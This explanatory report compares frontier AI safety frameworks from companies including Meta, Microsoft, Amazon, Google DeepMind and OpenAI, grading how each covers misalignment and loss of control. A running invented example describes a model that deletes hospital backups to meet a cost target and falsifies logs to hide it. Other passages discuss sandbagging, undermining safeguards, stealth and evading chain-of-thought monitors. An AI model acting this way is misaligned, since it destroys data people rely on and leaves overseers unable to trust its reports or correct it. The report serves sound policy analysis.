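# Frontier safety frameworks that omit misalignment risk

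## Safety frameworks, the Seoul commitments and misalignment risk

A frontier safety framework is a published document that sets out which severe risks an AI company tests its most capable models for, and what the company will do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research non-profit that introduced the idea. The twelve share most of their structure but differ over which risks to include, particularly misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims or showing behaviour that its developers did not intend.

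Two frameworks dated a day apart differed widely in how they treated misalignment. Version 1.1 of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), issued on 3 February 2025, listed six catastrophic outcomes, three involving cyberattack or fraud and three involving chemical or biological weapons. In all six, the harm comes through people who use the model. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), issued the next day, also dealt mainly with people using models to do harm, but it had a separate section on "deceptive alignment", the company's term for AI systems that purposefully undermine human control. Google DeepMind did not say how likely this was, but it made provisions for it.

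Both companies had signed the same set of promises the previous May, so the promises alone cannot explain the difference. The difference also did not last. Microsoft added loss of control to its framework in February 2026. Meta followed in April 2026 with version 2 of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which names loss of control as a third area of catastrophic risk.

### How a framework works

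Most frameworks centre on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls if-then commitments, in which a developer commits to certain precautions if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. Using such a commitment to reach a decision about a real model takes several steps, illustrated here with an invented model called Larch.

Larch's developer first chooses its risk domains, the categories of severe harm that the framework will cover. Suppose one is cyberattack. The developer then writes a threat model, a plausible story of how the harm would come about. In this one, a small criminal gang with little technical skill pays for access to Larch, breaks into a mid-sized company, copies the customer records and demands a ransom. The threat model shows that the gang could write the ransom note without help but would need Larch to string together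 the stages of an intrusion. The developer makes that ability the capability threshold, so Larch counts as dangerous once it can carry out a whole intrusion against a well-protected corporate network without an expert directing it.

Next, testers evaluate Larch by giving it the software tools that a gang would have and having it try to break into practice networks. Abilities can grow between rounds of tests, so Google DeepMind's framework provides for an "alert threshold", which a model should reach before it reaches the real one. Suppose Larch's developer has set its alert threshold at five successful intrusions out of ten, and Larch manages seven.

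The developer now needs safeguards. It can train Larch to refuse such requests, filter the model's inputs and outputs, and close the accounts of customers who keep trying. It also has to guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief who has them can remove the refusals. Someone senior then decides what to do about the remaining risk. Under Meta's first framework, the company would release a model at moderate risk, withhold it at high risk, and stop development at critical risk if no safeguard reduced the risk. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

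Each step is based on the one before. If nobody writes a threat model in which Larch itself is the source of the harm, the framework will have no threshold for that case, and so no tests or safeguards for it. The company may still study the problem elsewhere, but it has made no public promise about what it would do.

Much therefore depends on how a company defines a threat model. Meta defined it as the process of identifying how "different threat actors could leverage frontier AI" to cause a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues use a wider definition, which includes how a system could be exploited or misused, "or otherwise cause harm". A model that acts badly of its own accord easily fits the wider definition but does not obviously fit Meta's, because no threat actor is involved. Meta did reserve the option to add entirely new risk domains later, and it used that option in 2026.

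### What the companies signed in Seoul

Most of these frameworks exist because of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. On 21 May 2024, at the opening of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to them. Each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai.

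The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered paragraphs. The first four contain most of the substance. A company must assess the risks of its models throughout their life, including before deployment and, where appropriate, during training. It must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it arrived at them, and give examples. It must describe the safeguards that will keep risks below those thresholds and the procedure it will follow if a model crosses one. In the extreme case, it must not develop or deploy the model. The remaining paragraphs cover investment in these methods, internal accountability and openness to outsiders.

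The text of the commitments does not name any risk domains, so it mentions neither biological weapons nor loss of control. Cybersecurity appears only as a way to protect model weights. Each company was to decide for itself which risks were severe, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. The closest the text comes to guidance is a phrase in the first paragraph about the risks of "foreseeable use and misuse". A model that misbehaves during ordinary work could arguably come under "use", but nothing in the commitments would have corrected a company that considered only human attackers. The accompanying press release, the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), gave just one example of a risk to measure, misuse "by bad actors".

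Leaving out misalignment therefore did not breach the commitments. Shortly after the deadline, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) concluded that most of the original signatories, including Meta, had failed to meet every component of the promise. Whether or not that verdict is right, the wording of the commitments gives no ground for counting a missing risk domain as a failure.

The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined just before the deadline, on 7 February 2025. That brought the number of signatories to 20, three days before the Paris summit opened. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, records eleven signatories with published frameworks and seven without. It treats two more as partial cases, because IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its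 devices. Nvidia later published a framework too, which brought the total to twelve. The other eight signatories can't be included in a comparison of frameworks, though they have also promised nothing about misalignment.

Governments were more specific than the companies about misalignment. On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies' announcement, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union adopted a separate statement at the same summit, published in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model able to help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons. They recognised the same of a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", whether by getting round safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They wrote of the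 need to prevent "misuse or misalignment". Their criteria for judging a model's risk include its propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. The companies' commitments list similar factors for setting a threshold (capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts) and end with a catch-all for "other relevant risk factors", but the list omits propensities.

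The ministerial statement rules out one explanation for the omission, that nobody in official circles had raised the subject by the time the companies wrote their frameworks. The United States, home to Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, was among the countries behind the statement, though China, home to Zhipu.ai, was not. The commitments ask companies to align their thresholds with relevant international agreements that their home governments have joined, but the statement is hard to count as one, since the ministers only recognised and noted things and set no duties for companies. They also planned to work with companies on proposals for thresholds before the Paris summit, which suggests that they regarded the matter as unfinished.

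### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is harm done by a person who uses a model as a tool. It differs from misalignment in where the bad intention or behaviour comes from, and it may not be possible to tell the two apart from the damage alone.

Suppose an AI model called Larch manages data storage for a hospital group, and one night the backups of the patient records disappear. Either misuse or misalignment could cause this loss. If it was misuse, a dismissed administrator whose login still worked may have persuaded Larch to delete the backups. If it was misalignment, nobody wanted them deleted. Staff may have told Larch to bring storage costs under a target by morning, and Larch deleted the backups to meet it, then altered the log so that the monitoring software showed a routine clean-up.

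Larch needed much the same abilities in both versions. It had to find the backups and get past the deletion lock, and in the second version it also had to edit a log. A good capability test might have warned of either. Cancelling old logins and filtering out malicious requests would have stopped the administrator, but these safeguards would not have helped in the second version, where the login was valid and the request was innocent. There the hospital would have needed narrower permissions, a log that Larch could not edit, and some evidence beforehand of what the model tends to do under pressure to hit a target. That evidence is hard to get. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, so good conduct in a test may not carry over to real use.

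Loss of control means that people lose the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. Whether the hospital has lost control of Larch depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", but the hospital can presumably still switch Larch off. The EU Code of Practice, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes it, defines it more broadly, as the risk that people can no longer *reliably* direct, modify or shut down a model. A model that falsifies its own logs is at least partway to meeting that definition.

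Misalignment and loss of control overlap heavily, and writers often treat them as one subject, but either can occur without the other. A person might deliberately instruct a system to escape its developer's control, which would be misuse leading to loss of control. People might also hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back, even if no model misbehaves. Conversely, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) says that sufficient safety measures might keep even an unaligned system under control, but that researchers dispute whether any measures would suffice for a highly capable one. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for the severe scenarios: the system has the capabilities to undermine control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. A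 framework built wholly on capability thresholds measures only the first condition, but it can still be cautious if it assumes the worst about the second.

### Four grades of coverage

Several frameworks track capabilities related to misalignment, such as a model's ability to operate autonomously or do AI research, so a simple split between frameworks that cover misalignment and those that ignore it would be inaccurate. The comparison instead uses four grades created for this reference, which neither the companies nor METR use.

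| Grade | What the framework contains | What it would require for Larch |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Only harms that people do with the model, or ordinary product faults | Nothing on Larch's own conduct |
| Proxy only | A threshold for autonomy or automated AI R&D, without considering the model's own aims | Tests of whether Larch can work alone or speed up AI research |
| Named without threshold | Misalignment or loss of control as a risk, with no level that triggers action | Some attention to the risk, at the developer's discretion |
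| Named with threshold | The risk, and a level at which the developer must respond | A test for that level, and a stated response if Larch reaches it |

Automated AI R&D (AI systems doing the work that produces better AI systems) gets only a proxy grade because companies can track it for reasons other than misalignment, even though a misaligned model that builds its successors is a worrying prospect. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind placed machine-learning research under *misuse*, because somebody might steal or abuse a model that accelerates AI progress. In the same revision, it removed an older risk domain called autonomy and explained that its misalignment section now covered most of the advanced autonomy risk. The company evidently saw automated AI R&D and misalignment as different enough to justify the rewrite.

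The top two grades can also be hard to tell apart. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes capability levels for misalignment, but it describes them as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and it sets no explicit criteria for how much risk is acceptable. This report counts such a framework as naming the risk with a threshold because it describes a level of ability to look for, but it only just qualifies.

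METR's summary of the threat models in each framework, as of December 2025, roughly sorts the companies into three groups. Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI had headings for misalignment or loss of control. Anthropic, OpenAI, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon had headings for autonomy, self-replication or AI research. Meta, G42, Cohere and Nvidia had none of these. But headings are a poor guide to the text beneath them. Bengio and colleagues, summarising the same G42 framework, list "autonomous operation" among the risks it covers, which would put G42 in the second group.

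## Frameworks that left misalignment out

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, published its framework in early February 2025 without setting a threshold for autonomy. The initial list of hazardous capabilities that METR quotes from the full document has only two entries, biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. G42's website described autonomous operation as a potential future addition. However, the company's press release announced thresholds for "autonomous decision-making risks", and The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework* (2025) listed "autonomous operations in specialised fields" among the areas that G42 would examine. Bengio and colleagues, who credit the framework with covering "autonomous operation", may have counted the future addition.

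Because summaries can mislead in this way, the grades below rest on the wording of the frameworks as first published, all by March 2025. That wording is good evidence of what a company publicly committed to do, although these commitments are voluntary and METR found that all twelve frameworks provide for revising them. It is a poor guide to what the company's staff believed or did. Meta wrote that its first framework did not reflect every risk it assessed or every evaluation it ran, and Microsoft and Amazon both presented theirs as one part of a larger programme. Any of the six companies may have tested its models for deception without promising to, and a company can also name a risk and then do little about it.

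Amazon and G42 both acknowledged help from METR, which had discussed self-replicating models in an earlier comparison of frameworks. At least these two companies therefore had advisers who knew the subject.

### Threats that need a human attacker

As METR quotes G42's thresholds, the biological one covers a model that enables a person with only introductory biology to develop a weapon, or that helps someone design weapons with much greater potential for damage. The cyber one covers "automating powerful cyber offensive operations" in a way that could cause critical damage. Its wording doesn't mention an attacker, so a model that began such an operation unprompted would arguably meet the threshold.

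G42 describes its deployment safeguards as protection against misuse. They include prompt filtering, which doesn't help when a model misbehaves without a harmful prompt, and detection of anomalous behaviour, which might detect a misbehaving model. But the framework doesn't commit G42 to looking for a model acting on its own, so its coverage of misalignment is graded as absent.

Meta's method is much more elaborate. Meta starts from a catastrophic outcome, such as the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network. It writes threat scenarios that would lead to that outcome and lists the abilities a model would need for each, such as solving hacking exercises at a professional level. Testers look for those abilities and, if they find them all, test whether the model could carry out the scenario. A model reaches the critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning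 the scenario would not happen without that particular model.

Meta also published four criteria for deciding which outcomes to include, and misalignment fits them surprisingly well. The outcome must be catastrophic and impossible to bring about with existing tools. A model that escaped its developers' control and did great damage would meet both conditions. The effects must also be immediate or irremediable, which is close to how Bengio and colleagues define loss of control.

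The remaining criterion, plausibility, is the one people would dispute. Meta asked for a causal pathway to the outcome and at least one scenario along it that testers could simulate. That week, Google DeepMind recommended similar simulations, which it called control evaluations, in which a red team checks whether the safeguards would hold against a model trying to undermine human control. So a company could at least write a scenario for testers to run, even if it still doubted the pathway.

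Meta's definitions had already excluded misalignment. Meta included threat actors in its idea of threat modelling and defined a catastrophic outcome as one that could follow from *access* to frontier AI, which requires somebody to have that access. Its introduction is broader and refers to outcomes that arise from the "development or release" of a model. That would include a model that misbehaved in the laboratory before any outsider used it, but Meta left out this possibility when it explained how to write a scenario.

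Two other passages come close to addressing misalignment. In the first, on preparing reliable tests, Meta said that evaluators should account for capabilities that could spoil the results, "such as deception". A model that deceives its testers is already behaving in a way its developers did not intend, but Meta treated this as a measurement problem for evaluators to allow for while they tested for cyber and weapons abilities.

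In the second passage, Meta mentions automated AI R&D as an enabling capability that could make a model stronger than it looked in tests. METR classes this as elicitation, the effort to draw out everything a model can do, and found that Meta was the only company to treat automated AI R&D this way instead of as a threat. Because Meta set no threshold for it, the mention is too slight to count even as a proxy, and Meta's first framework also receives a grade of "absent".

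### Risk as a product fault

Cohere builds language models for businesses, and its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (2025) is closer to a product security policy than to a plan for catastrophes. It divides the risks of Cohere's models into malicious use, such as generating content for cybercrime, and harmful output in "ordinary, non-malicious use".

A misaligned model could fit in that second category, since it would do harm that no user had asked for. But Cohere's worked examples of unintentional harm are more familiar faults: a tool that summarises job applications in a discriminatory way and a coding assistant that writes insecure code.

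The assurance section of Cohere's framework describes how other companies set thresholds for catastrophic risks, citing autonomy and self-replication as examples. Misalignment would have belonged in that passage. Cohere acknowledged that long-term risks matter but chose to concentrate on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

Cohere uses what it calls a bright line instead of a capability threshold. It considers a model safe to launch when tests show no significant regressions from the versions it has already launched. This standard is relative and covers only what Cohere measures. If Cohere had never measured whether its models conceal their own mistakes, a new model that concealed more of them would pass.

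One risk on Cohere's lists, "excessive agency", does concern the model's own conduct. It is a security term for a system that has more permissions, or more freedom to act, than its job requires. The safeguards Cohere lists for models in use include human review and barriers against unintended network calls. These might well have saved the backups that Larch deleted in the hospital example, but without anyone asking whether Larch was inclined to delete things. Many of Cohere's customers run its models on their own servers, where the company cannot see what the models do and relies on the customer to monitor them. Cohere's grade is absent.

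Nvidia was not developing frontier models when it published its framework, but it explained how it would handle one. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) scores every model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its level of autonomy, and the highest of the three scores counts. On the autonomy scale, a model that only answers queries scores 1, and an agent that acts without the user's approval scores 5. A score of 5 calls for a detailed risk assessment and approval by an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee.

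Nvidia's autonomy scale records how much freedom the company has given a product, and isn't based on tests of the model's abilities. It also makes little difference to frontier models, because a "wide variety of undefined capabilities" earns a 5 on its own. Autonomy could affect the result only after Nvidia had restricted a model to a narrow use in order to lower its score. The case is borderline because the scale looks like a threshold for autonomy, which would make it a proxy, but "absent" fits better than "proxy only".

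The detailed assessment includes a formula for comparing hazards:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4 and each of the other factors from 0.5 to 2, with higher numbers for harms that last longer, arrive faster, or are harder to detect or predict, so scores range from 1 to 64. An engineer could apply the formula to misalignment unchanged. Suppose the engineer judged that Larch was very unlikely to delete the backups, but that the loss would be permanent, instant, hidden and impossible to predict. The score would be 1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2), or 16. A medium likelihood, which counts as 3, would raise it to 48. The formula gives heavy weight to harms that are hidden or unpredictable, which suits a model that falsifies its logs.

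Nvidia's list of hazards for frontier models omits misalignment. Simkin and colleagues name four hazards: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; persuasion and manipulation; and discrimination at scale. They cite OpenAI's account of frontier risk as one source for the list. According to METR, OpenAI's own framework at the time tracked cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. Nvidia's list therefore has discrimination where OpenAI's had autonomy.

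The Nvidia document never mentions loss of control, but it does include some of the remedies for it. To make hazards more predictable, Simkin and colleagues suggest restricting functions such as "self-assigning new sub-goals" and carrying out long tasks. To slow hazards down, they recommend keeping a person involved in every high-stakes decision. Both would be sensible precautions against a misaligned model. Unlike Cohere, they also accept that an assessment of frontier models has to consider speculative risks. An Nvidia team could have added misalignment to its hazards at any time, but the framework did not require it to.

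### Autonomy as a tracked capability

Microsoft and Amazon went further than the other four, because each set a threshold for something that a misaligned model would probably need.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) covers three capabilities: CBRN weapons, offensive cyberoperations and advanced autonomy. Microsoft defines advanced autonomy as a model's ability to complete expert-level tasks on its own, including AI research and development. It has four levels:

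| Level | What the model can do alone | What Microsoft requires |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person under an hour | Ordinary AI programme rules |
| Medium | More complex tasks, including a few hours' worth of software work, with human help when something goes badly wrong | Ordinary AI programme rules |
| High | A range of general tasks worth several days of human work, or the vast majority of coding at expert level | Further review and mitigations |
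| Critical | The whole AI R&D pipeline, at a fraction of the cost of human labour | Further review and mitigations |

At the upper levels of its weapons and cyber thresholds, Microsoft describes how much a model would help a person of a given skill do a particular kind of damage. The autonomy levels specify neither a person nor a kind of damage. Microsoft introduced all three capabilities as ones that "could be misused", so it presumably had a human misuser in mind for autonomy too, but the framework does not explain how the harm would come about. A reader cannot tell whether the worry is someone stealing the model, a customer abusing it, or the model itself.

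Misalignment would have belonged in that missing story. It might also have come under the "longer-term or more speculative capabilities" that Microsoft left to continuing research. Microsoft's list of safeguards includes one likely tool for detecting misalignment, automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering. Google DeepMind prescribed the same technique in its framework that month, specifically to catch a model working to undermine human control. Microsoft mentioned it in a passage mainly about abuse by users and did not specify what the monitors should look for.

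Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* was more explicit about the source of the harm, defining its thresholds as capabilities that could do significant harm to the public "if misused". They cover CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI R&D. A model reaches the third threshold when it could take over from people the whole job of creating and releasing new frontier models, if those new models would themselves bring severe risks. Amazon's examples of those risks are better CBRN weapons and better methods of cyberattack, so automated research counts mainly because it could contribute to harm in the other two domains. Amazon also added "or other severe risks" when it introduced the threshold. That phrase could include misalignment, but it is broad enough to cover almost any severe risk.

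Amazon's framework lists alignment training (training models to behave as the company wants) among its safeguards, and describes input and output filters as a way to respond quickly to "gaps in model alignment". Amazon therefore recognised that this training could fall short, but it treated a shortfall as a weakness that a malicious user might exploit, and made no separate provision for a model that misbehaved without such a user.

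The framework also applies only to frontier models "developed by Amazon". It has no provision for other developers' models, which Amazon sells access to through its cloud business, AWS. It covers AWS at length, but as the secure infrastructure on which Amazon trains and runs its own models. A customer who rents another company's model through AWS would have to consult that company's framework, if it had one.

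### How the six compare

| Company | Risk domains | One threshold | Closest approach to misalignment | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Biological threats, offensive cybersecurity | Enables someone with introductory biology to develop a biological weapon | Autonomous operation as a possible later addition | Absent |
| Meta | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons | Uniquely enables a scenario such as the automated compromise of a protected corporate network | Deception as a problem for testers | Absent |
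| Cohere | Malicious use, harmful outputs | No significant regression from earlier models | "Excessive agency" as a deployment risk | Absent |
| Nvidia | Cyber offence, CBRN, persuasion, discrimination | Top risk score for a wide variety of undefined capabilities | Limits on sub-goals that a model sets itself | Absent (borderline) |
| Microsoft | CBRN, offensive cyberoperations, advanced autonomy | Can do several days of general work alone | Autonomy levels, with no account of the harm | Proxy only |
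| Amazon | CBRN, offensive cyber operations, automated AI R&D | Can fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models | Automated AI R&D, as a route to weapons and cyberattack | Proxy only |

None of the six named misalignment as a severe risk. The two grades also differ less than they appear to, because Microsoft and Amazon described misuse in much the same terms as Meta and tracked one more capability. How much credit they deserve depends on whether that capability is an adequate proxy for misalignment.

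### Whether an autonomy threshold is a substitute

The case for accepting an autonomy test is that it measures capability, the first of Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for the severe scenarios. A model that loses track of its task after half an hour of independent work will not escape anyone's control, whatever its tendencies. A company whose model is far below the threshold therefore has a fairly good safety argument without measuring propensity, which is an advantage because models can often tell when they are being tested.

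Anthropic used autonomy as an early warning. Its framework, as METR quotes it, had a checkpoint for models that could do software engineering tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. The company described the checkpoint as a step toward managing systems that might earn money and use it to run copies of themselves in operations that would be hard to shut down. Microsoft's levels would flag a model at a broadly similar stage, while Amazon's threshold comes much later, when a model can fully automate frontier research.

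Neither Microsoft nor Amazon assesses what a model tends to do, but this alone does not show that their frameworks omit misalignment, because the levels for deceptive alignment in Google DeepMind's framework did not cover this either. In the wording that METR reproduces, a model reached the first level when it had enough of two capabilities, situational awareness and stealth, that the company could not rule out its "significantly undermining human control". Situational awareness here means the ability to work out and use the details of its own deployment, and stealth means the ability to get around basic oversight.

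Google DeepMind dealt with propensity by requiring developers to make a case that deployment would be safe even if the model were trying to undermine human control. A framework can therefore cover misalignment using capability thresholds alone, provided that it tracks the relevant abilities and that its response to a crossed threshold allows for a hostile model. Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks fall short on both counts, and the second failure is more serious.

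Microsoft's levels for these abilities measure how long and difficult a task the model can manage. A competent administrator might do what Larch did at the hospital in an afternoon. That would put Larch at medium, where Microsoft could deploy it under its ordinary rules. Larch was dangerous because it hid what it had done, and task length is only a rough guide to a model's ability to do that. But the loss of one hospital group's backups is far smaller than the disasters these frameworks address. A model would probably need to work alone for much longer to cause one of those, so the levels may fit the worst cases better than they fit Larch. General ability also tends to improve both endurance and concealment, which would make task length a better guide in practice.

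Microsoft's planned response is harder to defend. If Larch reached the high level, Microsoft would add refusal training and monitoring for abuse, which, as at the hospital, would not help when the request was innocent. It would also tighten security to prevent theft of the model's weights, and some security measures would help against misalignment too, although that wasn't their purpose. For critical models, Microsoft expected to limit the bandwidth between the systems that hold the weights and the outside world, which would also slow down a model trying to copy itself out. But apart from the brief mention of chain-of-thought monitoring, little in the list would affect what Larch did with permissions it already had.

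Amazon's response has a larger gap. Amazon promised that once a model reached the threshold for automated AI R&D, it would add safeguards to stop people from drawing out the dangerous capability after deployment, and would not release the model publicly without them. But a company with a model that could replace its researchers would most likely use it internally first. A misaligned model could do great harm there, for instance by sabotaging the safety training of its successors. The framework required the evaluation team to report the result to senior leadership and applied its rules on securing the weights, but it put no other limit on internal use. In March 2025, METR did not count Amazon among the seven companies with conditions for halting development.

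Microsoft's levels would give the same rating to two models that both work alone for days, even if one reports its failures and the other covers them up. Because "further review" is open-ended, conscientious reviewers could still look into how each model behaves and hold back the second. But the framework did not ask them to, and outsiders could not tell whether they had.

Read literally, one rule in Microsoft's framework is strict enough to make up for these omissions. After adding safeguards, Microsoft was to reassess the model to ensure that its capabilities now rated low or medium, and it would pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. No safeguard, short of making the model worse, can reduce the time it is able to work alone from days to a few hours. On this reading, Microsoft had promised not to release any highly autonomous agent, which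 would protect people from misaligned agents better than most policies written for that purpose.

Elsewhere in the same document, however, Microsoft wrote of keeping a model's *risk* at low or medium, which would allow it to release such an agent with enough safeguards. This is the more likely meaning, because Microsoft sells AI tools to programmers. Its reviewers would then have to decide which risk the safeguards needed to reduce, and misuse was the only risk the framework described.

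## Frameworks that address misalignment or loss of control

Google DeepMind's first framework was similar to Microsoft's. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025) acknowledged that version 1.0, issued four days before the Seoul commitments, dealt mainly with misuse. Its autonomy domain would count only as a proxy for misalignment risk. Over the next two years, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic added misalignment to their frameworks. xAI and Naver made loss of control a main category, and Magic set a threshold for models that can copy themselves.

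All six faced the same difficulty, which is that testers can't observe a model's aims. Testers can watch Larch break into a practice network, but asking Larch about its aims would prove little. A company that wants a threshold for misalignment therefore has to choose a measurable proxy for it.

### The ability to evade oversight

Google DeepMind's framework bases its misalignment thresholds on the abilities a model would need to undermine human control without being caught. The February 2025 revision introduced two levels of "instrumental reasoning", which roughly means working out the steps that serve a goal, and version 3.0 kept them that September. A model reaches Level 1 when it has enough situational awareness and stealth to threaten human control.

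At the hospital, Larch would need situational awareness to discover that the monitoring software reads only one log and that nobody checks the backups before morning. It would need stealth to alter that log without setting off an alarm. Testers could test for both by giving Larch a copy of the hospital's systems and asking it to find out who monitors what, then to delete a file unnoticed. Because the testers ask for the bad behaviour, they can learn what Larch is capable of without having to determine its goals. A model that fails when told to try is unlikely to succeed unprompted, unless it failed on purpose.

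Level 2 uses the same two abilities, but a model reaches it only when Google DeepMind could not detect or rule out the danger even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its chain of thought. Monitoring was also the only remedy the company offered. At level 1, it might run an automated monitor over the model's chain of thought in high-stakes internal uses, while the level 2 entry for mitigations reads "future work". The company had said in February that it did not expect automated monitoring to be enough in the long term.

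Google DeepMind called the approach exploratory because the field was so new. Version 3.0 therefore recommended no security level for models that reached either threshold. It also left misalignment off its list of domains where severe risks seemed most likely to arise, and a footnote gave the exploratory status as the reason. Version 3.0 did not require the company to act if a model reached level 1.

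The firmer commitments in version 3.0 concerned automated AI R&D. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explained that a model able to accelerate AI research brings its own misalignment risks, because it might act without direction and its developers would probably build it into their own work. The company therefore extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of such models. (A safety case is a structured, assessable argument that the risk is acceptably low.) Amazon's framework had no comparable check on internal use.

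Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, merged misalignment and AI R&D into one risk domain and dropped the word "exploratory". It kept Level 1 almost word for word as the "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level. This level belongs to a new class of tracked capability levels, which Google DeepMind sets below its critical capability levels to cover significant but not severe harm. Once a model reaches this level, the company must periodically assess the remaining misalignment risk, including the risk from sensitive internal uses such as automating AI research or building security infrastructure. It can deploy the model externally, or put it to those internal uses, if its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level or if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the propensities that would make it dangerous.

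The framework now contains a commitment where it previously had only an illustration, but it no longer includes Level 2. Chain-of-thought monitoring is still the example of a safeguard the company might add. A careful assessor would presumably notice if the monitoring had stopped working, but the framework no longer treats that failure as a separate level of danger.

There is also some reason to be suspicious of relying on a model's propensity. The misalignment levels in version 3.0 depended only on what a model could do. Version 3.1 allows the company to deploy a model with the dangerous abilities if it judges that the model isn't inclined to use them. That could be reasonable for a model with a long record of good conduct, but much of the evidence would come from tests, which models can often recognise.

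Google DeepMind's framework also treats misalignment as severe only at its two AI R&D levels, which is odd because a model that might be "significantly undermining human control" sounds like a severe problem. A model reaches the lower level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and the higher level when it could fully automate any Google team working on AI capabilities at roughly comparable cost. Only critical levels such as these have alert thresholds and require a safety case. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, judged the revision an improvement overall but noted that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

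Google DeepMind's framework has earned the grade of named with threshold since version 2.0. Until April 2026 it earned it on a technicality.

### OpenAI's borrowed threshold

OpenAI took a different approach, treating misalignment as important mainly once a model is dangerous for some other reason. Its December 2023 framework tracked model autonomy, so it counts as proxy only. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), split that category. AI self-improvement became one of three tracked categories, alongside biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity. OpenAI sets thresholds for tracked capabilities and measures them for every deployment the framework covers. The other parts of autonomy did not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking, so they became research categories, for which OpenAI studies the threat and develops tests but sets no thresholds.

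Two of OpenAI's research categories describe misaligned behaviour quite directly. Sandbagging means performing differently in a test than under real conditions, which would make the test unreliable. Undermining safeguards includes deceiving people, colluding with the models meant to provide oversight, and planting vulnerabilities in safety code. OpenAI defines both as an "ability and propensity", so unlike Google DeepMind's levels, they cover what a model tends to do.

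OpenAI's suggested response to sandbagging is either to draw out the model's full ability or to assume the worst that the evidence allows. Suppose Larch completes three practice intrusions out of ten, but testers find signs that it is holding back and think it might really manage eight. Unless OpenAI found a way to draw out Larch's full ability, it would treat Larch as a model that manages eight. If a model that undermines safeguards also has High or Critical capability in a tracked category, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards work despite the behaviour that testers found.

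This makes some sense, because a deceptive model still needs a means of doing severe harm, and the tracked categories are OpenAI's list of means. But only the High threshold for cybersecurity calls for safeguards specifically against misalignment. A model reaches that threshold when it can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI must then have the safeguards in place before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI reasoned that a model with such skills, if it could also work alone for long periods, might get past the sandboxes and monitors that the company relies on to manage every other risk.

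By contrast, OpenAI requires only security controls for a model that reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement. A model meets this threshold if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Such a model would probably write code for its successors, which would give it a better opportunity for undetected sabotage than most models will have. At the Critical threshold, where research is fully automated, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Under long-range autonomy, OpenAI also lists a misalignment report for any model with High capability in any tracked category, but only as a "potential response".

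OpenAI also set out the kinds of claim that could show a misaligned model won't cause severe harm. Applied to the hospital, they would be:

- Larch cannot carry out the harmful task alone.
- Larch reliably applies human values in unfamiliar situations.
- Larch follows instructions as intended, even vague ones.
- People and other AI systems would catch the deletion in time.
- Larch lacks the permissions to delete the backups at all.

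The claims about values and instructions need evidence of how Larch tends to behave, while those about oversight and permissions could hold whatever its aims and match the remedies the hospital needed. OpenAI called its examples illustrative and did not specify how strong the evidence must be. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticized the same lack of specificity for safeguards in general and concluded that the document therefore "isn't much of a commitment". It still considered the new treatment of misalignment much better than the 2023 version's, which it said had one sentence on alignment.

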